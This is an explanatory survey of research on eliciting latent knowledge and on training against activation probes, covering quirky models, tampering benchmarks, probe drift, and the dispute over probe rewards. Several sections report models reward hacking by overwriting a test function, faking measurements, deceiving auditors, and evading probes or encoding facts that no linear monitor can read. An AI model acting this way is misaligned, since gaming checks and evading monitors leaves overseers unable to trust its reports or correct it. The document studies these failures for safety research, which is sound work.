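Other contestants tried to require answers that are useful as well as varied. They proposed rewarding the reporter when a second AI can reconstruct the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. Random answers would help little with that. But a reporter could pass on information in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as ARC's example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Restricting the wording and demanding consistent answers makes such codes harder to construct, and ARC awarded prizes to proposals that did this well, but it could still describe situations in which a code would evade these restrictions.

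These counterexamples prove that the labels and the proposed penalties don't guarantee an honest reporter. They don't show how often ordinary training fails to produce one, which would take experiments to measure.

### Wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose output is unreliable in a known way. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. On addition questions, for example, the models treat a sum as correct for Bob if its first digit is one too high, so they accept 23 + 45 = 78.

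The researchers fitted linear probes to prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. With Alice, the model's output matches the true answer, so a probe could learn to track either. They scored each probe by how much of a gap in AUROC it closed. The gap runs from the AUROC of a probe that predicts Bob's answers to that of a probe trained and tested on correct answers with Alice. The best method closed 89% of the gap.

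In a harder test that is closer to ELK, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. A probe fitted on correct labels for Bob's prompts, which a developer would not have, reached about 0.86, so the activations contained almost all of the knowledge. Most of the shortfall arose because the probe fitted on Alice's questions had learned a somewhat different function, which is a mild form of the ELK failure.

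The choice of layer mattered a great deal, because probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that achieved at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90 on familiar data, the earliest layer with at least 0.88 qualifies. This rule is a crude, practical analogue of ARC's penalty for reading late parts of the computation, and it worked well here.

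They also tried to detect that something was wrong without finding the right answer. They recorded the probe scores from all layers on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far the scores for a new question differed from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method did less well on the three datasets where fine-tuning had barely changed the model's answers, which suggests that it responded at least partly to the change in behaviour and not only to the name Bob.

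The results are encouraging about going from easy questions to hard ones, but the probes had an easier task than ARC's reporter. Bob makes mistakes on easy questions too, so the training labels already ruled out his way of answering. The experiment had no feature like "what a person would believe", which would be right on every easy question and wrong only on hard ones. The best probe also did worse when fine-tuning changed all of a model's weights instead of adding a small set of adjustments, closing 69% of the gap instead of 76% on the models compared.

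### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, included a stronger alternative to the truth. It introduced four datasets, one of which represents the vault in short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list called the vault. Code for a "protector" and a "robber" then acts on the list, and three measurements record how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed list includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond and a rock of the same hardness remains. The protector's code has rewritten the functions that report shine and contents, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

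A small language model learned to predict the measurements. The researchers then tried to turn it into a detector that distinguishes a real diamond from a successful fake. They had 5,000 trusted programs, simple enough to rule out tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones for which the detector never received the true answer. In the trusted programs, "there is a diamond" and "all the measurements will indicate a diamond" are always both true or both false, so a detector that is accurate on them could be either a direct translator or a human simulator.

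The most successful method on several datasets used the fact that tampering sometimes fails. If one measurement indicates a diamond and the others don't, there has probably been tampering. The team fitted a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all three measurements agreed. This assumes that code that fakes all three measurements resembles code that fakes only one or two. On the diamond programs, the probe ranked real diamonds above fakes with an AUROC of 0.93. Another probe, fitted to distinguish trusted cases with good measurements from untrusted ones, had an AUROC of 0.91. The paper contradicts itself on whether such scores are close to those of a probe fitted on the true answers.

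Results were worse on other datasets. One contains stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. Probes fitted only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they usually ranked faked profits above real ones. The method based on failed tampering did better but was still far from perfect. On a fourth dataset, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no method beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues consider this dataset the closest to a problem that developers will soon face, although the task was also hard for the models they used.

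Easy examples alone were therefore not a reliable guide to hard ones, and the improvements came mostly from extra information about how tampering works. A water company could use this approach if each pump had several independent gauges, but it would gain much less if the only measurement were the policy's own report. Roger and colleagues also used fixed datasets, so their experiments did not reward a model for avoiding detection.

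### Truth probes without labels

If the trouble comes from labels that cover only easy questions, a researcher could try to do without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a probe that obeys a rule of logic. Each question appears twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities the probe gives to the two versions. The training loss is

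(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The loss doesn't use true answers, so a researcher can fit the probe on questions that nobody can answer. The researcher still needs a few labels at the end, because the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true".

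The weakness is that arbitrary features obey the same rule as truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of any question that mentions an odd-numbered pump, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its two probabilities are always 0 and 1, so they add up to 1 with no uncertainty and the loss is zero, although the probe doesn't track truth. In the paper's experiments, such methods picked up whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have similar trouble, for example in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know, which is very close to the problem of ARC's human simulator.

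Mallen and colleagues tested CCS on their quirky models. It closed 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when fitted on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when fitted on all the questions, as its inventors intended. CCS can use the hard questions because it needs no labels, but this supposed advantage made the result much worse. The CCS probes rarely switched to tracking the model's output, a useful property that Mallen and colleagues suggest building into a probe that also learns from labels.

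### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers later found the same weakness in methods that train a whole model instead of a probe. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) steers a model towards correct answers without outside labels. The researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked the model only which of two poems was better. As they expected, the method did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. Such methods can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

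Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because the usual datasets contain no feature more prominent than truth, have equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions that the model can answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested both unsupervised methods and training on easy examples. No technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining techniques only partly recovered the lost performance. This is the most direct recent evidence on ELK's central hope, and it is discouraging because a developer can't arrange for truth to be the most prominent feature in a real audit.

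Work on models with planted secrets has gone better, but for reasons that limit what it shows about ELK. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal computation. In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact, such as the user being a woman, while denying that they knew it. The techniques that worked best in all settings did not need access to activations. The researchers wrote the opening words of a reply, and the model revealed the secret as it completed the sentence.

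A developer should therefore try simple questioning before building a reporter. But people can understand answers such as a secret word or the user's gender, and can usually check them. ELK is about answers that people can't check, where an auditor couldn't tell whether an answer reflects what the model knows or is a plausible guess at what people would say.

Some newer readouts answer questions in ordinary language, as ARC's reporter was meant to. *Split Personality Training* (2026) mentions LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a decoder to interpret a model's activations. Its own method instead trains a second persona inside the model, which has direct access to the model's internal states. These readouts can express much more than a linear probe, but they still learn from examples whose answers people already know. A more expressive reporter is also better able to simulate a person.

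### Facts about the world and intentions

Even a perfect direct translator would leave part of the original problem unsolved. Christiano and colleagues deliberately ask about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and not about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. This keeps the questions clear, and it suits the vault example, where a search procedure proposes each plan openly as a list of actions. People can reject a plan that removes the diamond without knowing why it does so.

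A language model that writes reports generates the wording itself, and there may be no separate plan to inspect. Suppose the water company had a perfect translator for its policy. The company could catch the missing bearing fault by asking the translator about it, but it couldn't learn from the answer or the logs why the policy left the fault out. It therefore wouldn't know whether to expect other omissions where it hadn't thought to ask.

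Some harmful plans also involve no hidden fact of the kind the report covers. Christiano and colleagues set aside subtle manipulation, in which influences that look harmless at every step change a person's values over the years. They write that their version of ELK can't distinguish random events from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. They propose to deal with manipulation by other means, which they say need much more work.

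A developer could ask a reporter about intentions directly, if the policy represents them. Christiano and colleagues expect techniques that solve ELK to also help against an AI that behaves well in training while pursuing another goal. In both cases the developer has to favour an honest system over a dishonest one with the same training score. But the reporter would have to learn from examples of known intentions, which are much harder to obtain than labels for a diamond in an open vault.

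## How training changes what a policy readout shows

Even a probe that has learned the right function can fail once training changes the activations it reads. This can happen when training differentiates through the probe, when it uses the probe's score only as a reward, and when it doesn't use a probe. If a developer keeps refitting the probe as the activations change, training might eventually push the policy towards an encoding that no probe of that kind can read.

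In experiments, differentiating through a fixed probe broke the probe within 50 updates. Using the probe's score only as a reward had a milder effect, but it also shifted the activations away from the probe. Ordinary fine-tuning often makes old probes less accurate too, though a newly fitted probe usually works.

### A gradient through the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only source of safety training. One of the models was a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and another was a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. At each update the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, a probe scored the activations at every token of the answers, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to reduce

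average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

where z is the probe's score and a positive z means "harmful". The first part reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The second keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original's.

With a fixed probe, the first part fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests, with an average harmfulness score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Activations for harmful and harmless answers had all moved in the same direction, against the probe's weights, until the harmful ones lay on the safe side of its boundary. For example, if harmful answers scored +2 on average and harmless ones −2, lowering every score by 4 would move the averages to −2 and −6. The two groups would be as far apart as before, so the AUROC would not change, but a threshold at zero would no longer catch anything.

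A new probe still separated the groups, with an AUROC of 0.88 on the trained Mistral model and 0.90 on the trained Llama model, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. So training had made the original probe fail but left the encoding of harmfulness largely intact.

That isn't guaranteed when gradients reach the activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a training objective that made a model's activations more similar to a reconstruction of them. Newly fitted probes lost accuracy as well, so the training had removed whatever information the reconstruction couldn't recover.

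### The term that policy gradients leave out

The difference between this kind of training and a probe score used as a reward comes down to one term in a derivative. Let x be the prompt, y the policy's answer and π(y|x) the probability of that answer. Let h be the activations the policy computes for x and y, which depend on its weights θ. The reward is

R = r(y) − λ p(h)

where r(y) is the reward for the text, p(h) is the probe's score and λ is the size of the penalty. The average reward is the sum of π(y|x) · R over all answers. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two sums, one with ∇π and one with ∇R. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the full gradient is

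E[R ∇log π(y|x)] + E[∇R]

The text reward r(y) doesn't depend on the weights once y is fixed, so the second term equals −λ E[∇p(h)].

The first term changes how likely each answer is, and the second changes the activations that go with a given answer. Policy-gradient training treats R as a constant, which drops the second term. Researchers call a probe used this way "detached".

Suppose the pumping station policy writes one of two reports with equal probability. The report that omits the bearing fault has a text reward of 1 and a probe score of 0.9. The report that mentions the fault has a text reward of 0.6 and a probe score of 0.1. With λ at 1, subtracting the probe scores gives total rewards of 0.1 and 0.5, so the first term makes the honest report more likely. The second term would also lower the probe's score on the dishonest report. If that score fell to 0.1, the dishonest report's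 total reward would rise to 0.9, above the honest report's 0.5, with no change in its wording. With a detached probe, no part of the update directly lowers that score.

Some weight changes alter the activations without altering any output. For example, a weight change could rotate all of a network's internal vectors and undo the rotation in the weights that read them. Every text would keep its probability, so ∇log π would have no component in that direction and the first term would contribute no gradient along it. But a fixed probe would give different scores, so the second term would move the weights in that direction whenever doing so lowered the penalty.

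### How a detached probe can still fail

When the weights are fixed, each answer has a fixed score, so a detached probe can only favour some texts over others. It can therefore reinforce omissions that happen to score low, just as a frozen reader can.

The policy also uses the same weights for every text, so if training makes answer y more likely with a small step of size η, the probe's score on another answer y′ changes by roughly

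η · A · ∇log π(y|x) · ∇p(h′)

where A is how far y's reward lies above the group's average and h′ are the activations for y′. The last two factors are vectors, and nothing makes their product zero. If the weights that make a low-scoring omission more likely also feed the features that the probe reads, the step can lower the score on other omissions. Those then earn a higher reward, and later steps reinforce them. The activations can move a long way from the probe like this, even though no single step was aimed at them.

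Representation drift can start the same cycle if it happens to move the encoding of a hidden fault away from what the probe detects. The penalty for hiding faults then shrinks, so hiding them results in a higher reward than before.

The derivation shows which pressure is missing, but not how strong the remaining ones are. That has to come from experiments.

### A coding test that the policy can overwrite

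*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems. A function named in the prompt, run_tests(), checked each solution. The model could replace this function by writing its own with the same name, so a wrong solution could pass. Before training, the model replaced the function or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. After reinforcement learning with no countermeasure, it used this method to pass wrong solutions in 79% of its answers to test problems. In another 14%, it replaced the function even though its solution was correct.

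The team then added a linear probe to training in two ways, as a penalty and as a screen. The penalty subtracted as much reward from a flagged answer as a correct solution earns. The screen removed flagged answers from the training update.

With the penalty, none of the three runs learned to cheat and the final cheating rate was 0%, although the probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training. A simulated detector that was right 90% of the time did worse, and one of its three runs learned to cheat. The team suggests that the probe may respond to precursors of cheating. With screening, one run learned to cheat. In that run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of all answers, so the cheating answers it missed made up most of those left to train on.

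The interpretation of the 0% depends on whose activations the probe read. The team fitted the probe to the original model's activations. The post says that running the probe while the policy generates its answers would have saved time, which suggests that the probe read the current policy's activations during training. In the 2026 follow-up, Wong and colleagues state explicitly that their probes read the policy's own activations.

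### Longer runs and a less specific probe

The follow-up was much less encouraging. It used ten runs per condition instead of three and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. Its standard probe was also a general deception probe fitted to unrelated datasets, whereas the earlier one was trained on examples of this particular trick. With an ordinary penalty based on the new probe, the model learned to cheat in most runs.

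Part of the reason is that the reward favored cheating even before the policy had learned to evade the probe. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points and each flag subtracts 3, so if the probe catches a share t of cheats, cheating earns 3.5 − 3t on average. When cheating typically starts to spread, the policy solves about 35% of problems honestly, which earns about 1.55 points, or about 1.25 after subtracting penalties for false alarms. Cheating therefore earns more than honest attempts unless the probe catches at least about three quarters of cheats. In tests on this task, the deception probe caught 51%.

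The incentive to cheat can't be the whole explanation. A simulated detector that was right 70% of the time and made random errors suppressed cheating at least as well as a real probe, although the incentive to cheat was about as strong. A real probe tends to miss the same kinds of answer every time, which gives the policy a pattern to learn, while random errors don't.

Wong and colleagues measured drift by scoring the same text twice, once on the trained policy's activations and once on the original model's. If a cheating answer scores 0.8 on the original and 0.5 on the policy, the drift is −0.3. With the standard probe penalty, drift averaged −0.24. This drift appeared only after cheating had become common, so examining only the final model would be misleading about how the evasion began.

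In some of the most worrying runs, the penalty suppressed cheating but the probe's scores drifted. The team fitted a specific probe to cheating answers from three earlier training runs and used it as a penalty. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds, no model learned to cheat and there was no drift. With new seeds, the penalty still suppressed cheating, but the drift was −0.32, meaning the probe now gave lower scores to the same bad answers. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have concluded that the penalty worked, and might then have trusted the probe in an audit.

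### Stronger signals, more evasion

The follow-up also varied how strongly the probe influenced training. The team changed the penalty size and the probe's threshold, and compared screening, a fixed penalty for scores above the threshold, and a penalty proportional to the score. They summarised each setting by the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps.

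A larger share correlated with less cheating (−0.65) but also with more drift away from the probe (−0.24). Weak penalties failed even without evasion, because the policy kept cheating despite the occasional loss. With a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers, which still had low probe scores.

Screening with a probe produced no measurable drift, even in runs that learned to cheat through answers the probe missed, so drift isn't just a by-product of learning to cheat. One plausible explanation is that a penalty pushes the policy away from flagged answers, which also moves the activations behind them, while screening doesn't push the policy toward or away from those answers. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

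The team also tested screening on two other tasks, combined with a more sensitive threshold and easier problems. When a medical chat model earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, this combination cut such agreement by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without that reward. It hardly helped when a model earned extra reward for detail in biographies and learned to invent facts. The probe detected only about 30% of the invented facts that emerged during training, compared with 68% of the examples in its own dataset.

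These experiments all used one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers. They are still the best evidence available on detached probes, because they measure behaviour and drift separately and repeat every condition ten times.

### A shortcut score in the reward

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, adapted the same coding task for two other models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They used 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to taking illegitimate shortcuts. In one pair, the speaker closes support tickets without fixing anything in one sentence and fixes the underlying problem in the other. The direction was the average difference between the activations for the two versions.

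During training, each answer got a shortcut score, measured in standard deviations z above the average of its group. The paper says that the score comes from the last token of the prompt. That would give all answers to one prompt the same score, so it presumably means the end of the whole text. Answers with a positive z lost reward in one of two ways:

r − αz  or  r · (1 − ασ(z))

where σ squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1. The change came before the step in which training compares the rewards within a group, so it also altered the average that the other answers were measured against.

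| Training | Cheating rate, Phi-4-mini | Cheating rate, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Subtracting the score | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Multiplying by the discount | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The formulas largely explain the gap between the two methods. At α = 2, which both used, a successful cheat worth 3.5 points with z = 1 keeps 1.5 points under subtraction, still more than the 0.5 for a wrong solution that runs. Under multiplication it falls to about −1.6. With α = 1, multiplication would leave it about 0.9 points, and Phi-4-mini still cheated 84% of the time in that setting. As with the penalties on Qwen3-4B, the outcome depends on whether cheating is still advantageous after the discount.

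Wu and Tang report that the shortcut direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original after reinforcement learning, a rotation of about 8 degrees at most. But they checked models trained without the shortcut score, so this is weak evidence about what happens when the score affects the reward. A stable direction also doesn't rule out the kind of shift that made the fixed harmfulness probe fail, where all the activations moved together.

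### When the internal score is the whole reward

A penalty leaves some other reward in place. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) removed that other reward in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and fitted a probe that predicted whether its answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. The probe raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when it was used only to choose the best of 16 answers.

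The probe's score then became the only reward. The probe read a copy of the policy that was repeatedly updated from the latest checkpoint, so this was a policy readout with a short delay. Both the average score and accuracy looked fine for about the first 30 steps, but over 100 steps the score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

In a second run, started from an earlier checkpoint, the collapse clearly happened because the probe had partly learned the style of correct answers. In its training data, these had tended to contain phrases such as "step by step" and "let me". By the end of the run, every answer had this style and fewer than 8% were correct. The failure was mainly a change in the text, so a frozen reader with the same flaw would have rewarded it just as much. Multiplying the probe's score by the real reward for correctness prevented the collapse, because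 a wrong answer could then receive at most 0.1.

Optimization may also have changed the role of the probe's direction inside the model. Before this training, pushing the activations along that direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them along a random one. Afterwards, it raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than a random push did. This is only weak evidence, because the test used roughly 100 examples.

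*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* found a similar gap in a robot controller without training it further. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, and selected the robot's actions by features associated with success. The selected actions had much higher feature scores, but the robot completed only one of four tasks, the same as with randomly chosen actions. Four tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

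### The dispute over detached probes

In 2026, researchers argued about whether it is acceptable to put a detached probe in the reward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had called training against the tools used to inspect a model "the most forbidden technique". When Goodfire announced a training platform that uses its probe-reward method, critics said the company was using this technique. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* defends some uses of the method.

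The post's best argument is that, because of the missing gradient term, nothing directly rewards new activations for the same text, so evasion should show up mostly in the wording, where people and other models can look for it. The post also argues that evasion is attractive only when honest behaviour is hard to find. A model trained to avoid false claims can easily earn the reward honestly, by stating what it knows and admitting what it doesn't. The post considers penalties on written reasoning riskier because people rely on that text to supervise the model, whereas nobody could read the raw activations in the first place.

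Critics answer that reinforcement learning is designed to optimize things without a gradient. If a policy that lies without triggering the probe earns the most reward, enough training will tend to find it. Suppose only one answer in 10,000 is a lie that the probe misses. The follow-up's runs were far shorter than those of large developers, but a run like them, with 256 answers per step for 400 steps, would still produce about ten such lies, and each would be reinforced.

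A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* objects that a policy that learns by trial and error might learn a general way to avoid triggering probes, which would also affect the probes kept for auditing. The commenter suggests that differentiating through a probe may break only that probe, because the gradient leads to the most direct way of evading it. Neel Nanda, who wrote the post, replies that he would prefer experiments to guesses.

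Both sides are partly right. The term is indeed missing, and the follow-up first found evasion through wording, as the defenders would expect. But it then found drift under a detached penalty, so a penalty can affect the activations even without a direct gradient. Gupta and Jenner's *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) likewise reports that models can learn to evade some probes when rewarded for it, without any gradient through the probe.

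Whether the policy can earn reward honestly seems to matter more. On the easiest set of programming problems, 60% of the follow-up's unmonitored runs learned to cheat, compared with 100% on the hardest. Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count in each update, and cheating took over sooner as the limit got tighter. A detached probe is therefore most likely to keep working where the policy can already do the task honestly, and least likely to on the hard tasks where developers would most want it. This also fits the lie-detector study, in which undetected lies earned more reward than the truth.

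### Drift without a probe in the reward

A developer who doesn't use the probe in training still has to check whether it works on the finished model. Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, changed the models in twelve routine ways, and tested the original probes on the changed models' activations (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*).

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small add-on weights, caused a loss that large in 43% of cases and left the AUROC below 0.70 in 14%. None of this fine-tuning rewarded a change in the probes' scores.

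The damage depended heavily on what the probe was for. Across all the updates, including the harmless ones, the results were:

| Probe for | Median AUROC before the update | Median change | Cases that lost 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.85 | −0.09 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.02 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.01 | 21% |
| Requests that call for refusal | 0.99 | −0.01 | 8% |

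AUROC changed little after an update, but detection changed more at the low false positive rates that matter in use. At a false positive rate of 1%, the harmfulness probe typically caught 10 percentage points fewer positive cases. That figure assumes the threshold is reset for the updated model, so the loss could be larger if the old threshold is kept.

The refusal probe stayed fairly accurate even when the fine-tuning was about refusals, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily spoil the probe for it. When probes did lose accuracy, the information had usually survived in a slightly different form. Newly fitted probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, and a correction that realigned the activations without new labels repaired all 111 damaged cases on which Duan tried it.

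Other measurements range from no loss of accuracy to near-chance performance. A probe that Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted before ordinary reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.953 afterwards, compared with 0.982 for a newly fitted one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), harmfulness probes lost no accuracy when moved to models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps of training, and that a rotation accounted for only about half of that change.

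A probe can still work after a moderate rotation. If the direction that separates two groups turns by an angle φ away from the probe's weights, the gap between the groups' average scores is multiplied by cos φ. The probe keeps 87% of the gap at 30 degrees and none of it at 90 degrees. So the amount of drift matters more than whether there is any, and it probably depends on how much the training changes the model. Goodfire's reward probes still ranked responses well after training, but that training run had changed the policy only slightly.

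The effect of training also depends on where a probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how post-training affects what models encode about a text's authorship. Probes that read the text itself changed little, while probes at the position where the model forms its answer transferred only partly.

One proposed way to limit such changes is to keep the model's processing of the prompt close to its starting point. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL penalty on the model's token predictions for the prompt but not for its answers. On three tasks, this kept cheating below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. Swapping the prompt's activations between models could also transfer or reduce cheating. This suggests that learning to cheat partly involves a change in how the model represents the task. Such a change would shift a probe's readings even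 if the probe played no role in training.

### Refitting the probe during training

The obvious remedy for an out-of-date probe is to update it. Refitting the probe after every step completely changed the result in the Llama and Mistral experiments that differentiated through the probe. Harmful compliance fell, while general ability stayed close to the original model's. The same method raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

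The updated probes turned as much as 90 degrees from their starting direction, so the original probe would have been useless by then. Completely new probes still worked, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 before training) and 0.98 to 0.99 for honesty.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda worried more about refitting probes than about using a fixed one. A model can avoid detection by a fixed probe if its activations shift slightly, but a developer can then fit a new probe. If the probe keeps being refitted, the model can avoid detection for long only by encoding the concept in a way that no probe of that type can read. Nanda says refitting therefore puts more optimization pressure on "the property of being probeable".

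A policy can encode a fact in its activations so that no linear readout of them can recover it. Suppose two activations are each either 0 or 1, and the policy makes them equal when there is a hidden fault and different on a normal night. Each activation is 1 half the time in both cases, so no weighted sum of the two can separate faults from normal nights, and refitting the weights doesn't help. A later layer can still recover the fact by comparing the two activations.

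A commenter objected that a model that has moved its encoding in a simple way before will probably do so again, so refitting would keep working. The 2026 results support this so far, since the concept rotated and stayed readable. But the harmfulness runs lasted only 50 updates of 16 answers each, or 800 answers, while each run in the coding follow-up used more than 100,000 answers. Sending a gradient through the probe made each update more forceful, but 50 updates is still a short test of what happens in the long run. Some later layers also became harder to read when the researchers discarded the probe and fitted a new one from scratch after each update.

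Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, also trained models against probes and found little need for many different probes if a developer can fit a new one after training. This use of refitting is less demanding because the model is never trained against the new probe.

Refitting also produced odd behaviour. The retrained Llama and Mistral models almost never refused outright. Asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers were broken text. A newly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a recipe, so it was partly detecting the topic. The researchers also tested their new probes mostly on answers written by other models or the original model. Those tests show that the trained model still encodes harmfulness or dishonesty when it processes such text. Testing whether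 a probe could still detect the trained model's own concealed intentions is harder and would require examples of the model concealing something.

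## Using both kinds of reader: rewards, audits and separated updates

A developer can use a frozen reader to supply the reward and keep a readout of the policy's own activations out of training, using it only to audit the finished model. Training then doesn't directly reward the policy for fooling the audit. The readout can still drift, and the lies that survive training may be ones that both readers miss.

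This is the most practical of the combined designs. Another compares the policy's activations with those of its original version on the same text. This works very well on narrowly trained models but may reveal little about ordinary ones. A third design, so far only proposed, would let the reward change a model's goals but not the beliefs that a probe reads.

### Why critics want an untouched detector

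In *AGI ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's output, never on how the model arrived at it or on the tools that inspect the process.

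His main evidence was an OpenAI experiment on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. When OpenAI penalized reasoning about cheating, the model cheated less at first, but with more training it cheated again without mentioning it. The monitor read text, so the result applies to activations only by analogy. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal.

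Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that nobody yet knows whether activations need the same protection. All training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and activations may offer better stand-ins for some purposes, such as checking whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He also doubts there is much to protect yet, since he knows of no lie detector he would trust. He argues that evading a probe only needs to be harder than learning to behave honestly.

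A commenter replied that an audit needs a detector that no one has trained on. If a developer trains on behaviour, an auditor can still look at the chain of thought, and after that at the activations. If the developer has trained on the activations too and the detector finds nothing, the bad behaviour could be gone or the model could be hiding it. Nanda answered that activations can be read in many ways, and that a nonlinear probe might still work after a linear one fails. He is more worried about refitting a probe during training, because that might make the new probe a developer would want for the audit unreliable.

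### Goodfire's plan, and one set of tools for each job

The company at the centre of the dispute wants to go beyond probe rewards. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability tools to choose what a model learns from each example. Suppose a model trains on arithmetic solutions written in pirate speech. It gets better at arithmetic, but it also starts to talk like a pirate. To see both effects, the company splits the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and estimates how strongly the training update involves feature k as

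average over tokens j of aₖⱼ (dₖ · gⱼ)

where aₖⱼ is how active the feature is at token j, dₖ is its direction and gⱼ is the gradient at that token. The developer could then keep the arithmetic and leave out the pirate speech.

Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns to encode the same thing another way. Goodfire's principle is to avoid "fighting backprop", the procedure that computes gradients, and instead change the training so that it no longer rewards the unwanted lesson. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath gave the example of inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that cheating is allowed. The model can then cheat on the task without learning to ignore instructions in general. Some of Goodfire's own methods were still unpublished at the time, so outsiders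 had little basis for judging them. McGrath said that some versions add almost no computation and others add a lot.

Balsam and McGrath accept more of the criticism than they appear to in the public argument. They would not use these methods on a leading company's newest model yet, or use them to try to make a model less deceptive. McGrath would first want evidence from auditing games that auditors do at least as well after such training as before it.

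For the audit, Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools to train and a different set to test. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly. A developer tests a finished model only once, so it can use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. The company calls this solution hypothetical and notes that many of its tools share an assumption about how models encode information, which limits how different the two sets can be.

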